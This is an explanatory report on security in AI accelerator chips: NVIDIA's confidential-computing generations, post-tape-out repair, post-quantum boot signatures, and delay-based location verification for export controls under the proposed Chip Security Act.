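NVIDIA gave an unusually open account of its methods in August 2025, when Adam Zabrocki and Marko Mitic spoke at the security conferences Black Hat and DEF CON about the small control processors inside NVIDIA's chips. Each chipset has 10 to 40 of these processors, according to Black Hat's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025). In 2016, NVIDIA began replacing its own Falcon design with processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set that lets companies add their own security features.

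NVIDIA divides the firmware on these processors into partitions. A small program called a separation kernel isolates them with help from the hardware, so an attacker who takes over one partition should not be able to read the others. In the device key example, this would be a second protection for the key, since other firmware may run on the security processor alongside the code that uses it.

The company also writes its most important firmware in SPARK, a programming language that allows mathematical proofs about a program. Suppose firmware copies a message into a 256-byte space. A tester can try many message lengths but may miss one that overflows it. In SPARK, the programmer states that the length never exceeds 256, and a tool proves this for every input or shows where it can't prove it. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* lists the boot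 ROM and the separation kernel among the parts written in SPARK.

Security Point Break presents this as a switch from patching to proof. *Proving Safety at Scale*, by Bristol, gives a more modest account, even though Bristol works for AdaCore, which supplies SPARK tools. The proofs cover selected modules, which can call code in other languages such as C. Mitic's advice for that other code was to "test for what you cannot prove". The proofs Bristol describes also concern particular kinds of error, such as overflows and access to the wrong memory. They would not show that a designer had chosen the wrong rule about who may read a key.

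NVIDIA's offensive security team attacks new hardware features before release, and what it learns goes into the next generation of chips. Zabrocki leads this work. Neither Security Point Break nor Bristol reports how many flaws the team has found or whether it has ever delayed a tape-out. In October 2026, owners of consumer cards exploited a flaw in signed SEC2 firmware, which shows that mistakes have reached older products. The flaw is weak evidence about the newer methods because the firmware may predate them.

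### What gives way to speed, size and deadlines

According to Tehranipoor, designers have to balance power, area, speed and security. Redundant defences take up space, use power or slow the chip down. For example, adding a second copy of a processor to catch errors takes about twice the area.

OpenTitan's release notes are a rare public record of designers removing a defence. Before the production tape-out, the team reduced the chip's area and removed one layer of the scrambling that protects data in its memories. The notes list these as separate changes, so the team may have removed the layer because it added too little protection to be worth keeping, regardless of the space saved.

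An accelerator is a very large chip and the root of trust takes up a tiny part of it, so area is less of a problem. Designers have more reason to cut back on protections that affect every memory access, as Intel did when it removed the tree of counters from its server chips.

Schedules may matter more than chip area. OpenTitan's engineers found that adding defences late disrupts functional testing, because the new circuits need their own tests and change what the existing tests cover. They now finish the defences before completing the functional tests. A company that leaves security until the end has to repeat some tests or accept gaps when it has the least time. A R and Maitra write that the industry long treated hardware security checks as "good to have".

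In 2024, 75% of chip projects were behind schedule, up from about two-thirds historically, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Siemens EDA reports that only 5% of those surveyed in 2026 said their chip worked well enough on the first manufacturing run, compared with 14.4% two years earlier. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline up to 2024 was especially steep among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies. Several of those companies design AI accelerators.

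Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits from concern about these figures. Most failed first runs have nothing to do with security, and an extra run can help, since engineers can repair flaws found in the first chips. OpenTitan had engineering samples before its production chips. The surveys count delays and extra runs, but not the security checks that companies shortened or skipped to meet a deadline. The claim that companies cut security work first when time is short is plausible, but no public figures confirm it.

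### What outsiders cannot check

Customers can't see most of this process for the accelerators they use. A R and Maitra were not allowed to disclose the bugs in Marvell's designs, and demonstrated their methods partly on artificial ones. Kanuparthi and Khattri say that companies often describe hardware flaws in general terms, such as "access control", to avoid revealing design details. Such vague descriptions make it hard for another company to learn from the flaw, or for a customer to tell whether the next generation of the chip still has it.

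Even OpenTitan is not fully public. Anyone can inspect the RTL, but not the complete physical design that the factory received. The tape-out checklist is confidential by default, and some of the project's fault-simulation tools are available only to members at the Silver level or above.

An outsider can still test a finished chip, as Gu and colleagues did when they read the H100's control registers from the host. This can reveal a leak but can't prove that there are none. To confirm that the device key doesn't leak, a customer would need the circuit code, the statements that engineers proved about it, and evidence that the layout matches the code. Accelerator makers do not normally release any of these.

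Independent researchers also have no common way to compare products. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, found no standard platform for testing the security of AI accelerators. It adds that most research has been on GPUs and little on TPUs and newer designs, so a lack of published flaws in those chips may only mean that few people have looked for them.

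## How do protections change from one generation to the next?

NVIDIA's confidential computing began as a limited trial on the Ampere generation, and the company has promised a trusted execution environment (TEE) that covers a whole rack of Rubin GPUs. Each generation added new circuits, but customers often waited more than a year for the software that enabled them. Driver and firmware updates can fix many flaws after tape-out, but a mistake in read-only boot code usually remains for the life of the chip.

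| Generation | Announced | What it protects in confidential mode | What stays exposed | When customers could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | May 2020 | Secrecy of data in part of the GPU's memory | Code; the host could also alter code and data | Limited preview with Microsoft |
| Hopper (H100) | March 2022 | Code and data in GPU memory, and PCIe traffic | NVLink traffic; HBM, if someone opens the package | One GPU: February 2024. Eight GPUs: 2025 |
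| Blackwell (B200) | March 2024 | The same, plus NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs | HBM, if someone opens the package | One GPU: by August 2025. Eight GPUs: later, with driver 590 |
| Rubin | January 2026 | As promised: 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them | Hard to judge before outsiders have tested it | Eight-GPU systems with x86 CPUs: support reported in October 2026 |

### From one GPU to eight

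NVIDIA designed the A100 without a confidential mode. Its engineers later realised that new firmware could close off part of the chip's memory so that only the SEC2 security processor could move data out, after encrypting it. This kept data secret but not code, and a malicious host could still change either and make a model give wrong answers. NVIDIA called the feature Ampere Protected Memory to distinguish it from full confidential computing.

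Closing those gaps required new circuits. The engineers asked for them late in the H100's development, but the hardware teams still managed to add the firewall and the encrypting copy engines that protect data on its way into the chip.

The first general release allowed only one GPU per virtual machine (NVIDIA, 2024). An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 400 gigabytes of weights would have needed at least five. Customers with large models had to wait for Protected PCIe, a mode that gives one virtual machine eight Hopper GPUs. When NVIDIA announced that mode, it said it had removed encryption from the NVLink connections to improve performance.

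In a forum thread titled *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a customer asked whether a physical attacker could read the NVLink traffic. The reply confirmed it and called the design an explicit trade-off between performance and security. It added that NVLink analysers are probably hard to buy, that the attacker would have to modify the circuit board, and that the tap might disturb the signal enough for someone to notice. These difficulties are real, but cheap memory interposers have already weakened a similar argument by AMD.

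Blackwell has circuits to encrypt its NVLink connections, which software could not have done fast enough. A Blackwell GPU exchanges 1.8 terabytes a second over NVLink, more than 160 times the 11 gigabytes a second that Yin and Wang measured for encrypted copies from the host to a B300. A reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, says the new circuits run at or near the full speed of the link. Asad and Grunseid still measured a 13% slowdown in training on eight B200s.

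Blackwell's memory protection depends on the product. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the RTX Pro 6000 encrypts traffic with its memory chips, which sit outside the processor's package. The notes do not mention this encryption for the B200, whose HBM is inside the package, and Yin and Wang describe the B300's memory as unencrypted. This suggests that NVIDIA encrypts memory only where an attacker could reach the wires without opening the package.

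### Direct access and the rack

Blackwell was also meant to eliminate the staging buffer by using TDISP, the standard that lets a GPU read a virtual machine's protected memory directly. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, this requires a compatible CPU, a Blackwell GPU, and suitable firmware and drivers. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must also be able to pass the encrypted traffic through. If any of these parts is missing, the system still uses the staging buffer. NVIDIA's driver 590 still used staging buffers.

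Rubin's largest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to an entire rack. NVIDIA describes it as one security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus in the domain and that it is the first rack-scale platform to do so.

Blackwell racks use NVIDIA's Grace CPU, which doesn't support confidential computing, according to a comparison by Aubrey, NVIDIA's director of technical marketing. The newer Vera CPU supports it, so a model too big for eight GPUs can, in principle, run inside one protected region without its intermediate results crossing an unencrypted link.

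Customers who use Vera also no longer rely on Intel's or AMD's CPU protections, which researchers have broken repeatedly. But Vera's protections are new, and outsiders have had little time to attack them. Its memory comes on removable modules, which make repairs easier but might also give an attacker somewhere to fit an interposer. Whether that would work depends on how Vera encrypts its memory and whether it can detect when an attacker has replaced current data with an older copy.

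A larger domain also has more parts that must all be sound. If every pair of GPUs used its own key, eight GPUs would need 28 keys and 72 would need 2,556:

number of pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

The customer has to check 108 processors instead of two, as well as the switches that connect them. If the chips trust each other after passing the check, an attacker who takes over one may be able to reach data from the whole rack.

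NVIDIA (2026) also expanded the Rubin platform after its launch, from six chips in January to seven in March, when it added the Groq 3. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) explains that Rubin GPUs can process a user's question and Groq chips in a separate rack can then generate the answer. NVIDIA's description of the security domain does not mention the Groq chips, so an operator who splits the work this way would have to find out how the second rack protects it.

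### What worked at launch

After announcing the H100, NVIDIA took 23 months to make confidential computing generally available on it. It took at most 17 months for a single B200. For Rubin, it took about nine months, if the October report is right that NVIDIA now supports the eight-GPU systems. Customers usually receive the chips months after the announcement, but these figures still suggest that the software is catching up faster than it used to.

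New hardware can start out with fewer working protections than the old. In August 2025, customers could protect eight Hopper GPUs in one virtual machine, although without NVLink encryption, but only one Blackwell GPU. In the forum thread on Blackwell, a customer with eight B200s found that NVLink did not appear in confidential mode, and was told that support would come in a later release. The customer later confirmed that all eight worked with driver 590.

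Key rotation has a similar history. AES-GCM encryption becomes less safe as one key protects more data, so the two sides of a connection should change keys from time to time. In February 2024, H100 customers who reached the limit on data per key had to restart the virtual machine. By August 2025, NVIDIA had added key rotation for single Hopper GPUs, but it still did not work on Blackwell or with Protected PCIe.

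Customers of cloud companies may wait even longer for new protections, because the provider has to build a service that uses them. Google presented its first confidential-computing service for Blackwell GPUs in spring 2026, about two years after NVIDIA announced the chips.

On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets a model developer rent a whole server and run it without the provider's hypervisor. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA extended its confidential computing at the same time to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 and to eight-GPU Rubin systems with x86 CPUs. The Grace Blackwell racks got this support 31 months after NVIDIA announced Blackwell. Google Cloud is adding support on its GB300 racks, and the AI company Cohere plans to use the bare-metal option in its Model Vault service.

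The Grace CPU has no TEE, but bare metal probably removes the need for some of what a TEE does. In a rented virtual machine, the CPU has to keep the provider's hypervisor out. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, and the developer controls the operating system but must check that the provider did not tamper with the firmware or management hardware before handing over the machine. This could give good protection against a remote administrator, but less against someone who can reach the server's memory, because Grace has no confidential mode to protect it.

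NVIDIA advertises a rack-scale TEE for the Vera Rubin NVL72, but Sina's list of newly supported systems does not include the rack. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* for confidential containers also omits it and lists nothing newer than Blackwell. In *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, Roach (2026) saw one of these racks running OpenAI's workloads in July, which showed that the rack could do real work but did not test its confidential mode. A buyer who needs the rack-scale protection should ask NVIDIA which driver and firmware versions support it.

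### AMD and Amazon

AMD has published less about protection on its accelerators. The MI455X has an on-chip root of trust and supports the SPDM messages that TDISP uses. A confidential GPU needs both, but by themselves they don't keep the host out of the GPU's memory.

AMD has the advantage of designing both server CPUs and accelerators, so it can develop both ends of the connection together. But its mistakes could then affect both. The Fabricked attack on AMD's CPUs, for example, would have exposed data before it reached a GPU.

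Amazon puts much of the protection for its Trainium accelerators outside the chip, in the Nitro chips and software that keep Amazon's staff out of the servers. Amazon can improve Nitro without waiting for a new accelerator, and a new Trainium generation can use protections that already work. However, restricting staff access is not the same as encrypting the accelerator's memory against a physical attack.

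### What can anyone repair after tape-out?

| Repair | What it can fix | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver update | Mistakes in software on the CPU | The driver bugs that GPUBreach used | The operator has to install it |
| Firmware update | Mistakes in code that the chip loads at start-up | The routing flaws behind Fabricked | Old signed firmware may still run |
| Fuse setting | Features that should be off, or old firmware that the chip should reject | A blown fuse that raises the oldest version allowed | Permanent, and only if the designers provided for it |
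| New board | Weak power monitoring, or a faulty controller outside the chip | A replacement for the H100's external root of trust | An owner may be able to undo the change |
| New silicon | Read-only code, missing encryption circuits and faulty fuse logic | NVLink encryption, which arrived with Blackwell | Does nothing for chips already sold |

Most flaws in the first two rows require little more than a restart from the owner. Firmware updates also have to guard against attackers reinstalling the old version. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, owners who move to version 1.8.0 of the Hopper firmware can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. NVIDIA gives no reason there, but a common one is to prevent a return to flawed versions. The restriction can inconvenience operators. Version 1.6.0 had a fault that could make a GPU disappear from the PCIe bus, and if a new version had a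 similar fault, going back would be the quickest remedy.

Designers can make more flaws repairable by keeping the boot ROM very short and moving everything else into firmware. They can also include a few patch slots, which hold replacement instructions for chosen places in the ROM. The factory writes the slots using fuses, so it can correct a small mistake without changing the circuits.

A maker can sometimes fix a faulty circuit without redesigning the whole chip. Chips often contain spare, unconnected logic gates. If the repair is small, engineers can connect some of these gates by changing only the upper layers of wiring, so the factory needs new masks only for those layers. Adding an encryption engine to every NVLink connection would be far too large a change for this method.

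### How long does corrected hardware take?

| Case | Starting point | Repair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked, on AMD server CPUs | Researchers told AMD in August 2025 | Firmware, by April 2026 | Up to 8 months |
| Boot ROM flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X1, used in the Nintendo Switch | Public in April 2018 | Factory patch through fuses, seen by July 2018; revised chip in August 2019 | About 3 and 16 months |
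| Meltdown, which let programs on Intel CPUs read protected memory | Researchers told Intel in June 2017 | First laptop chips with a hardware fix in August 2018; server chips in April 2019 | 14 and 22 months |
| Reading AMD's configurable chips through the back | AMD bulletin in February 2026 | Shielded Versal TR chips, with production planned for the first half of 2028 | About 2 years |
| TEE.fail, on Intel and AMD server CPUs | Public in October 2025 | None promised, since both companies exclude the attack | Open |

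Corrected silicon therefore takes roughly one to two years once a company decides to act, though accelerators may take longer. Meltdown and the Switch flaw were famous, so the companies responsible had strong reasons to hurry. The Versal TR is a new product, and AMD probably began developing its shield before the bulletin, so the full time may be longer than two years. The fix for a less publicized flaw could wait for a redesign the company had already planned.

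These times are hard to fit into NVIDIA's schedule. In the launch announcement for Rubin, chief executive Jensen Huang describes an "annual cadence", but a large chip takes longer than a year to design. If each chip takes three years and a new one appears every year, about three are in development at once. If someone finds a flaw today, it is usually too late to fix it in next year's chip. Designers may be able to fix it in the following one, but only the third can be designed fully with the flaw in mind.

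An attack can be published after a chip's design has gone to manufacturing. Researchers published TEE.fail in October 2025, two months after Huang said that the first six Rubin chips had taped out. If the attack had revealed a weakness in Vera's memory encryption, NVIDIA could have corrected the circuits only with a new manufacturing run. By March 2026, the Rubin chips were in full production.

Future products are already well advanced too. On November 17, 2026, NVIDIA announced a version of Rubin for scientific computing that it plans to release by 2028 (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7*). A company that wants a new protection in 2028 chips probably has to ask for it now.

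The H100 shows that a late request can succeed, but the rush may have caused problems. Gu and colleagues found leaks that they attribute to adding encryption to old software, and NVLink encryption was delayed until the next generation. One security benefit of yearly launches is that a missed deadline delays a protection by only about a year.

### Signatures in read-only boot code

Secure boot depends on a signature algorithm, and code in the boot ROM checks the first signature. Most chips in service use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which are secure only if the private key is too hard to calculate from the public one. A large quantum computer could calculate it, and so could anyone who found a good enough mathematical shortcut.

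An attacker with the private key could sign their own firmware, and every chip with the matching public key in its ROM or fuses would accept it. An ordinary firmware update would not prevent this, even if it checked all later stages with a stronger algorithm, because the ROM would still check the update itself with the old one. The attacker could replace the update with a forgery that skips the stronger check. A fuse that blocks old versions would not help either, because the attacker could give the forgery any version number.

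The replacements are called post-quantum signatures. The simplest kind uses only a hash function. Before signing a bit, the maker picks two secret numbers, *s0* and *s1*, and publishes their hashes. To sign a 0, the maker reveals *s0*, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published value. To forge a 1, an attacker would have to find *s1* from its hash, which is infeasible even with the quantum methods known today. Each pair of secrets is safe to use only once.

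LMS, a standard based on this idea, combines many one-time keys in a tree under a single public key. A tree with ten levels allows 2^10, or 1,024, signatures. That is too few for a busy website, but a chipmaker that signs 20 firmware versions a year could use the tree for 51 years. The chipmaker must record which keys it has used, because signing two different files with the same one-time key can let an attacker forge a signature on a third.

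ML-DSA, which the US standards agency NIST published in August 2024, doesn't need such records. In its strongest version, a signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a common elliptic-curve signature. This is a small burden for a GPU with billions of transistors, though the ROM code becomes longer and harder to check. The mathematics is also newer than RSA's, so Caliptra 2.0, the open root of trust, combines an elliptic-curve signature with a post-quantum one. An attacker has to break both.

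Hopper and Blackwell both appeared before NIST published ML-DSA, although NIST had approved LMS in 2020. An elliptic-curve key identifies each H100, so an attacker who broke that algorithm could also forge attestation reports. This may be easier to fix than the boot code. New firmware could derive a post-quantum key from the secret in the chip's fuses, but NVIDIA would have to certify that key while the old signatures were still trustworthy, because afterwards it could not tell a real chip from an imitation.

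The question became more urgent on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US post-quantum standards were not affected. Both companies plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027.

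The effect on accelerators depends on which algorithms are weak and how. If the weak algorithm is used in the key exchange between the driver and the GPU, the maker may be able to replace the exchange with an update, although an attacker who had recorded old traffic might still decrypt that traffic. If the algorithm is used for signatures that a boot ROM checks, chips already in service would keep accepting forgeries. A weakness that still takes enormous computing power to exploit may threaten a chipmaker's signing key before it threatens ordinary users, because one such key can protect millions of chips.

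For an existing H100 board, the external root of trust offers partial protection because it checks the first GPU firmware before the GPU's own ROM does. If the maker can update or replace this controller, it could require a post-quantum signature and block forged firmware that arrives over the network. This check would not stop an owner who can remove the controller. For new designs, the safest choice is to build checks for both kinds of signature into the ROM from the start, with a fuse that can later make the post-quantum check compulsory.

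### Old chips in service

Accelerators remain useful long after their makers release better designs. An A100 can still run many models, but no update can give it the H100's firewall. Eight H100s in Protected PCIe mode will always send unencrypted data over NVLink. Workstation cards that are vulnerable to Rowhammer will keep the same memory chips.

The owner can still reduce the risk by changing how the chip is used. An A100 has little need of a confidential mode if it runs only its owner's programs in the owner's guarded building, but it would be a poor choice for a customer who distrusts the provider. Cloud companies could help by telling customers which chip generation and firmware they are renting. Customers who use attestation can refuse versions with known flaws, though that check may fail on AMD's Milan CPUs.

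A resold card also has an unknown history. A previous owner may have left old firmware on it, changed its fuses or altered the board. The buyer can reinstall the firmware and request a new attestation report. The report would reveal unapproved firmware, but probably not an implant elsewhere on the board.

NVIDIA can revoke a chip's certificate so that it no longer passes attestation, but the chip would still work in normal mode, which doesn't require a certificate. It could lose its value to a bank or hospital and be sold cheaply to someone who only wants the computing power. That buyer may not mind the flaw that led to the revocation, but anyone who later rents the machine should know about it.

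## Who demands stronger hardware security, and can chips deliver it in time?

AI companies and cloud customers want chips that keep their data from whoever owns the server. The US government wants to check where exported chips are, even if their owners want to hide it. Foreign buyers want to be sure that the maker can't spy on their chips or switch them off. Software can already check the location of many chips in service. Keeping out an owner who is willing to open the hardware usually requires new circuits, and a large chip takes about three years to design.

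### What each party wants

AI companies that rent accelerators fear that the provider's staff, criminals or a foreign state will steal their model weights. OpenAI's May 2024 article *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* called for each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, and for developers to be able to encrypt weights so that only chosen GPUs could decrypt them. The H100 only partly meets this goal, because the customer's virtual machine decrypts the weights on the CPU before sending them to the GPU.

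A hospital that rents the same hardware also wants protection from the provider, but it may have no model of its own to protect. It mainly needs to show patients and regulators that the provider couldn't read patients' scans. It may rely on the data centre's guards to prevent physical attacks, but an AI company that expects a state to target it has less reason to trust them.

For a government that restricts exports, the adversary may be the chip's owner, or whoever the owner sells it to. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common route, in which a shell company legally imports GPUs into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of GPUs or 10,000. In 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. On December 3, 2026, he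 conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Foreign buyers worry about the chipmaker and the government that can give it orders. They run firmware that only NVIDIA can sign, and they can't read most of it. Buyers who use attestation also depend on NVIDIA's online services.

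Some of these demands conflict. A secret key that a chip's owner can't extract helps an AI company check a rented GPU and helps an export authority identify a smuggled one. But a foreign buyer who owns the chip may see the same key as a way for another country to keep some control over it.

### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced in May 2025. The original Senate text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The act would also make companies report credible information about possible diversion, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), which supports it.

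Later drafts are less strict. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extends the 180 days to one year. It also requires chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them, which seems to leave more room for measures outside the chip. The techniques must be feasible on the day the act becomes law, so Commerce could not base the requirement on a circuit that nobody has built yet.

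The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Huizenga then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would require the Commerce Department to begin assessing possible mechanisms on the day of enactment, in consultation with the public and the State, Defense and Energy departments.

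The act does not prescribe one technology. Companies could use site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip itself, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Signals are the hardest of these to evade. They are also the cheapest, according to a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University.

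By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final bill. Reporter Maggie Eastland writes that the act had changed little and would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

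Congress still has to pass the bill. It has passed such a bill every year for half a century, but a headline beside Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* describes support for this one as tenuous. Congressional leaders had not released the final text when Eastland wrote, so the deadline remains uncertain. If the act became law around the start of 2027, a 180-day deadline would fall in mid-2027 and a one-year deadline at the end of 2027.

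### Measuring distance by delay

A chip can't prove where it is by reporting its own position, because the owner could fake the report. Delay-based location checks rely on the speed of light instead. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

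greatest distance = 300 km × (reply time − signing time) / 2

Both times are in milliseconds, and the division by two accounts for the journey there and back.

Suppose an exporter says that a GPU is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds. If the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign, the limit is:

300 × (4 − 1) / 2 = 450 km

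Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal would need more than 17 milliseconds to get there and back. This GPU therefore can't be in Shenzhen. The real distance is probably much less than 450 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route.

The check can show that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away, because the network may be busy. The landmark can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only add time.

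Uncertainty about the signing time also loosens the distance limit. If signing takes between 1 and 6 milliseconds, the landmark can safely subtract only 1 millisecond. Each extra millisecond of signing adds 150 kilometres to the limit, so an honest chip could appear up to 750 kilometres further away than it would with the fastest signature. A circuit that always answered after the same short delay would solve this, but it would have to be built into a new chip.

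According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, the method can identify which country a chip is in, and developers have demonstrated it on H100s. How well it works depends on the country. Malaysia is far from China, but Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A landmark in Hanoi could rule out China only if the signal made the round trip in under a millisecond, and even a chip that really is elsewhere in northern Vietnam might not meet that limit. More landmarks would help, as long as the smuggler doesn't control them.

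### Relays, stolen keys and silence

A smuggler with the GPU in Shenzhen could place a relay in Singapore to reply to the landmark. This can get past a check based on internet addresses, but not one based on delay. The relay doesn't have the chip's key, so it has to forward the landmark's random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which takes at least as long as a direct connection between the landmark and Shenzhen.

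The smuggler also can't pass a location check with another GPU's signature, because the check requires a signature from one specific chip and every H100 has a different key. In the TEE.fail attack, any genuine GPU could supply the attestation report because the customer wasn't expecting a particular one.

If the smuggler has copied the GPU's key, the check fails. An ordinary computer beside the landmark could sign the number at once, making a GPU in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. Nobody has publicly extracted an H100's key, but owners have defeated other limits that NVIDIA built into its chips.

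The amount of smuggling the check prevents would then depend on the time and work needed to steal each key. If a laboratory had to open every chip and spend a day on it, a shipment of 10,000 would keep one laboratory busy for 27 years. If a flaw let software read the key, the same shipment might take an afternoon. A key that requires physical work to extract could therefore be good enough against large-scale smuggling, even though the same protection would not be enough for a single valuable secret.

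The smuggler's easiest option is to keep the GPU from ever responding. This is suspicious, but GPUs also stop responding when they fail. If 1% fail each year, that accounts for about 1,000 out of 100,000, and a few hundred smuggled ones would not stand out in the total. An authority would have to look for clusters of unresponsive chips at one company and ask to see the broken hardware.

### Fleet Intelligence

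NVIDIA already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that does part of this work. NVIDIA presented it in December 2025 as an optional service for customers to monitor their GPUs, and made it generally available in May 2026. On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's public hearing, NVIDIA said it would require the tool at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and that the new measures particularly affect NVIDIA's partners in Malaysia and Singapore.

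The tool's software runs on the host, reads data about the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service. NVIDIA says the service also uses attestation. It estimates location from communication delays and data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Operators can then show US export officials which chips they have and where.

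CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that NVIDIA has not disclosed penalties for customers who refuse. NVIDIA has also not given a start date or said exactly how it will check locations.

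The tool's biggest weakness is that it runs on a computer the GPU's owner controls. A dishonest owner could alter the open-source software to report false temperatures or serial numbers. Forging a GPU's signature would be harder, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that the tool's attestation covers only Blackwell and Vera Rubin, although the tool also runs on Hopper. The H100, a Hopper GPU, can sign reports and has passed delay checks in demonstrations, so NVIDIA could probably extend attestation to Hopper through software.

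A shell company that resells its GPUs without installing them would never run the tool. Inspections can catch this, but they don't always take place. Huang told the Senate that NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States, after being unable to inspect some shipments. NVIDIA has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

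The announcement weakens one of the industry's arguments. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. NVIDIA did not comment to the press on his claim. It now requires something similar to the act's requirements from some of its customers, although a tool that works with a willing customer may still fail against a smuggler.

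Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company, for example, can rent GPUs that stay in Malaysia. The Commerce Department introduced rules in November 2026 to restrict such remote access, and NVIDIA says it will apply them worldwide.

### Backdoors and kill switches

Opponents argue that tracking would make chips less secure. A part of the chip that responds to unknown parties on the network gives attackers something new to probe, and a database of the world's accelerator locations would be valuable to a spy or saboteur. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the effects could spread to allied countries that rely on American technology.

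How serious this is depends on the design. A delay check could use the H100's existing attestation functions, which would add little to the chip. A monitoring program on every host, connected to a central service, adds more. The exposed NVIDIA monitoring tools that Lava found show that operators don't always protect such software.

Opponents also cite the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. Two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal permission could combine the halves and listen. In 1994, researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption but evade the surveillance. Each call had to begin with a block of data that identified the chip's key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected that block. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took an average of 65,536 (2^16) attempts.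 Critics also feared that someone would steal the stored keys. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned the plan.

The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair, because Clipper required the government to hold secrets that could decrypt private calls, whereas a landmark needs only the chip's public key. An attacker who broke into a landmark might learn where chips are but could not decrypt anyone's data. Blaze's result is more relevant, because it shows how a determined owner can keep using a chip while evading its controls.

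The remaining objection concerns trust. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with US export rules for China. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building them in would be a gift to hackers. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and China has its own reasons to steer companies towards Chinese chips. But a buyer who can't read most of the firmware can't fully check NVIDIA's denial, and other countries may start to ask whether the chips have backdoors.

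Buyers who left NVIDIA would currently give up a lot of performance. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by FDD Action, estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Distrust may therefore cost American companies little at first, but it gives other countries a reason to pay for alternatives.

Supporters reply that the act does not require a kill switch. It would let the authorities find a chip but not disable it. NVIDIA could not use Fleet Intelligence to switch off smuggled GPUs either, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

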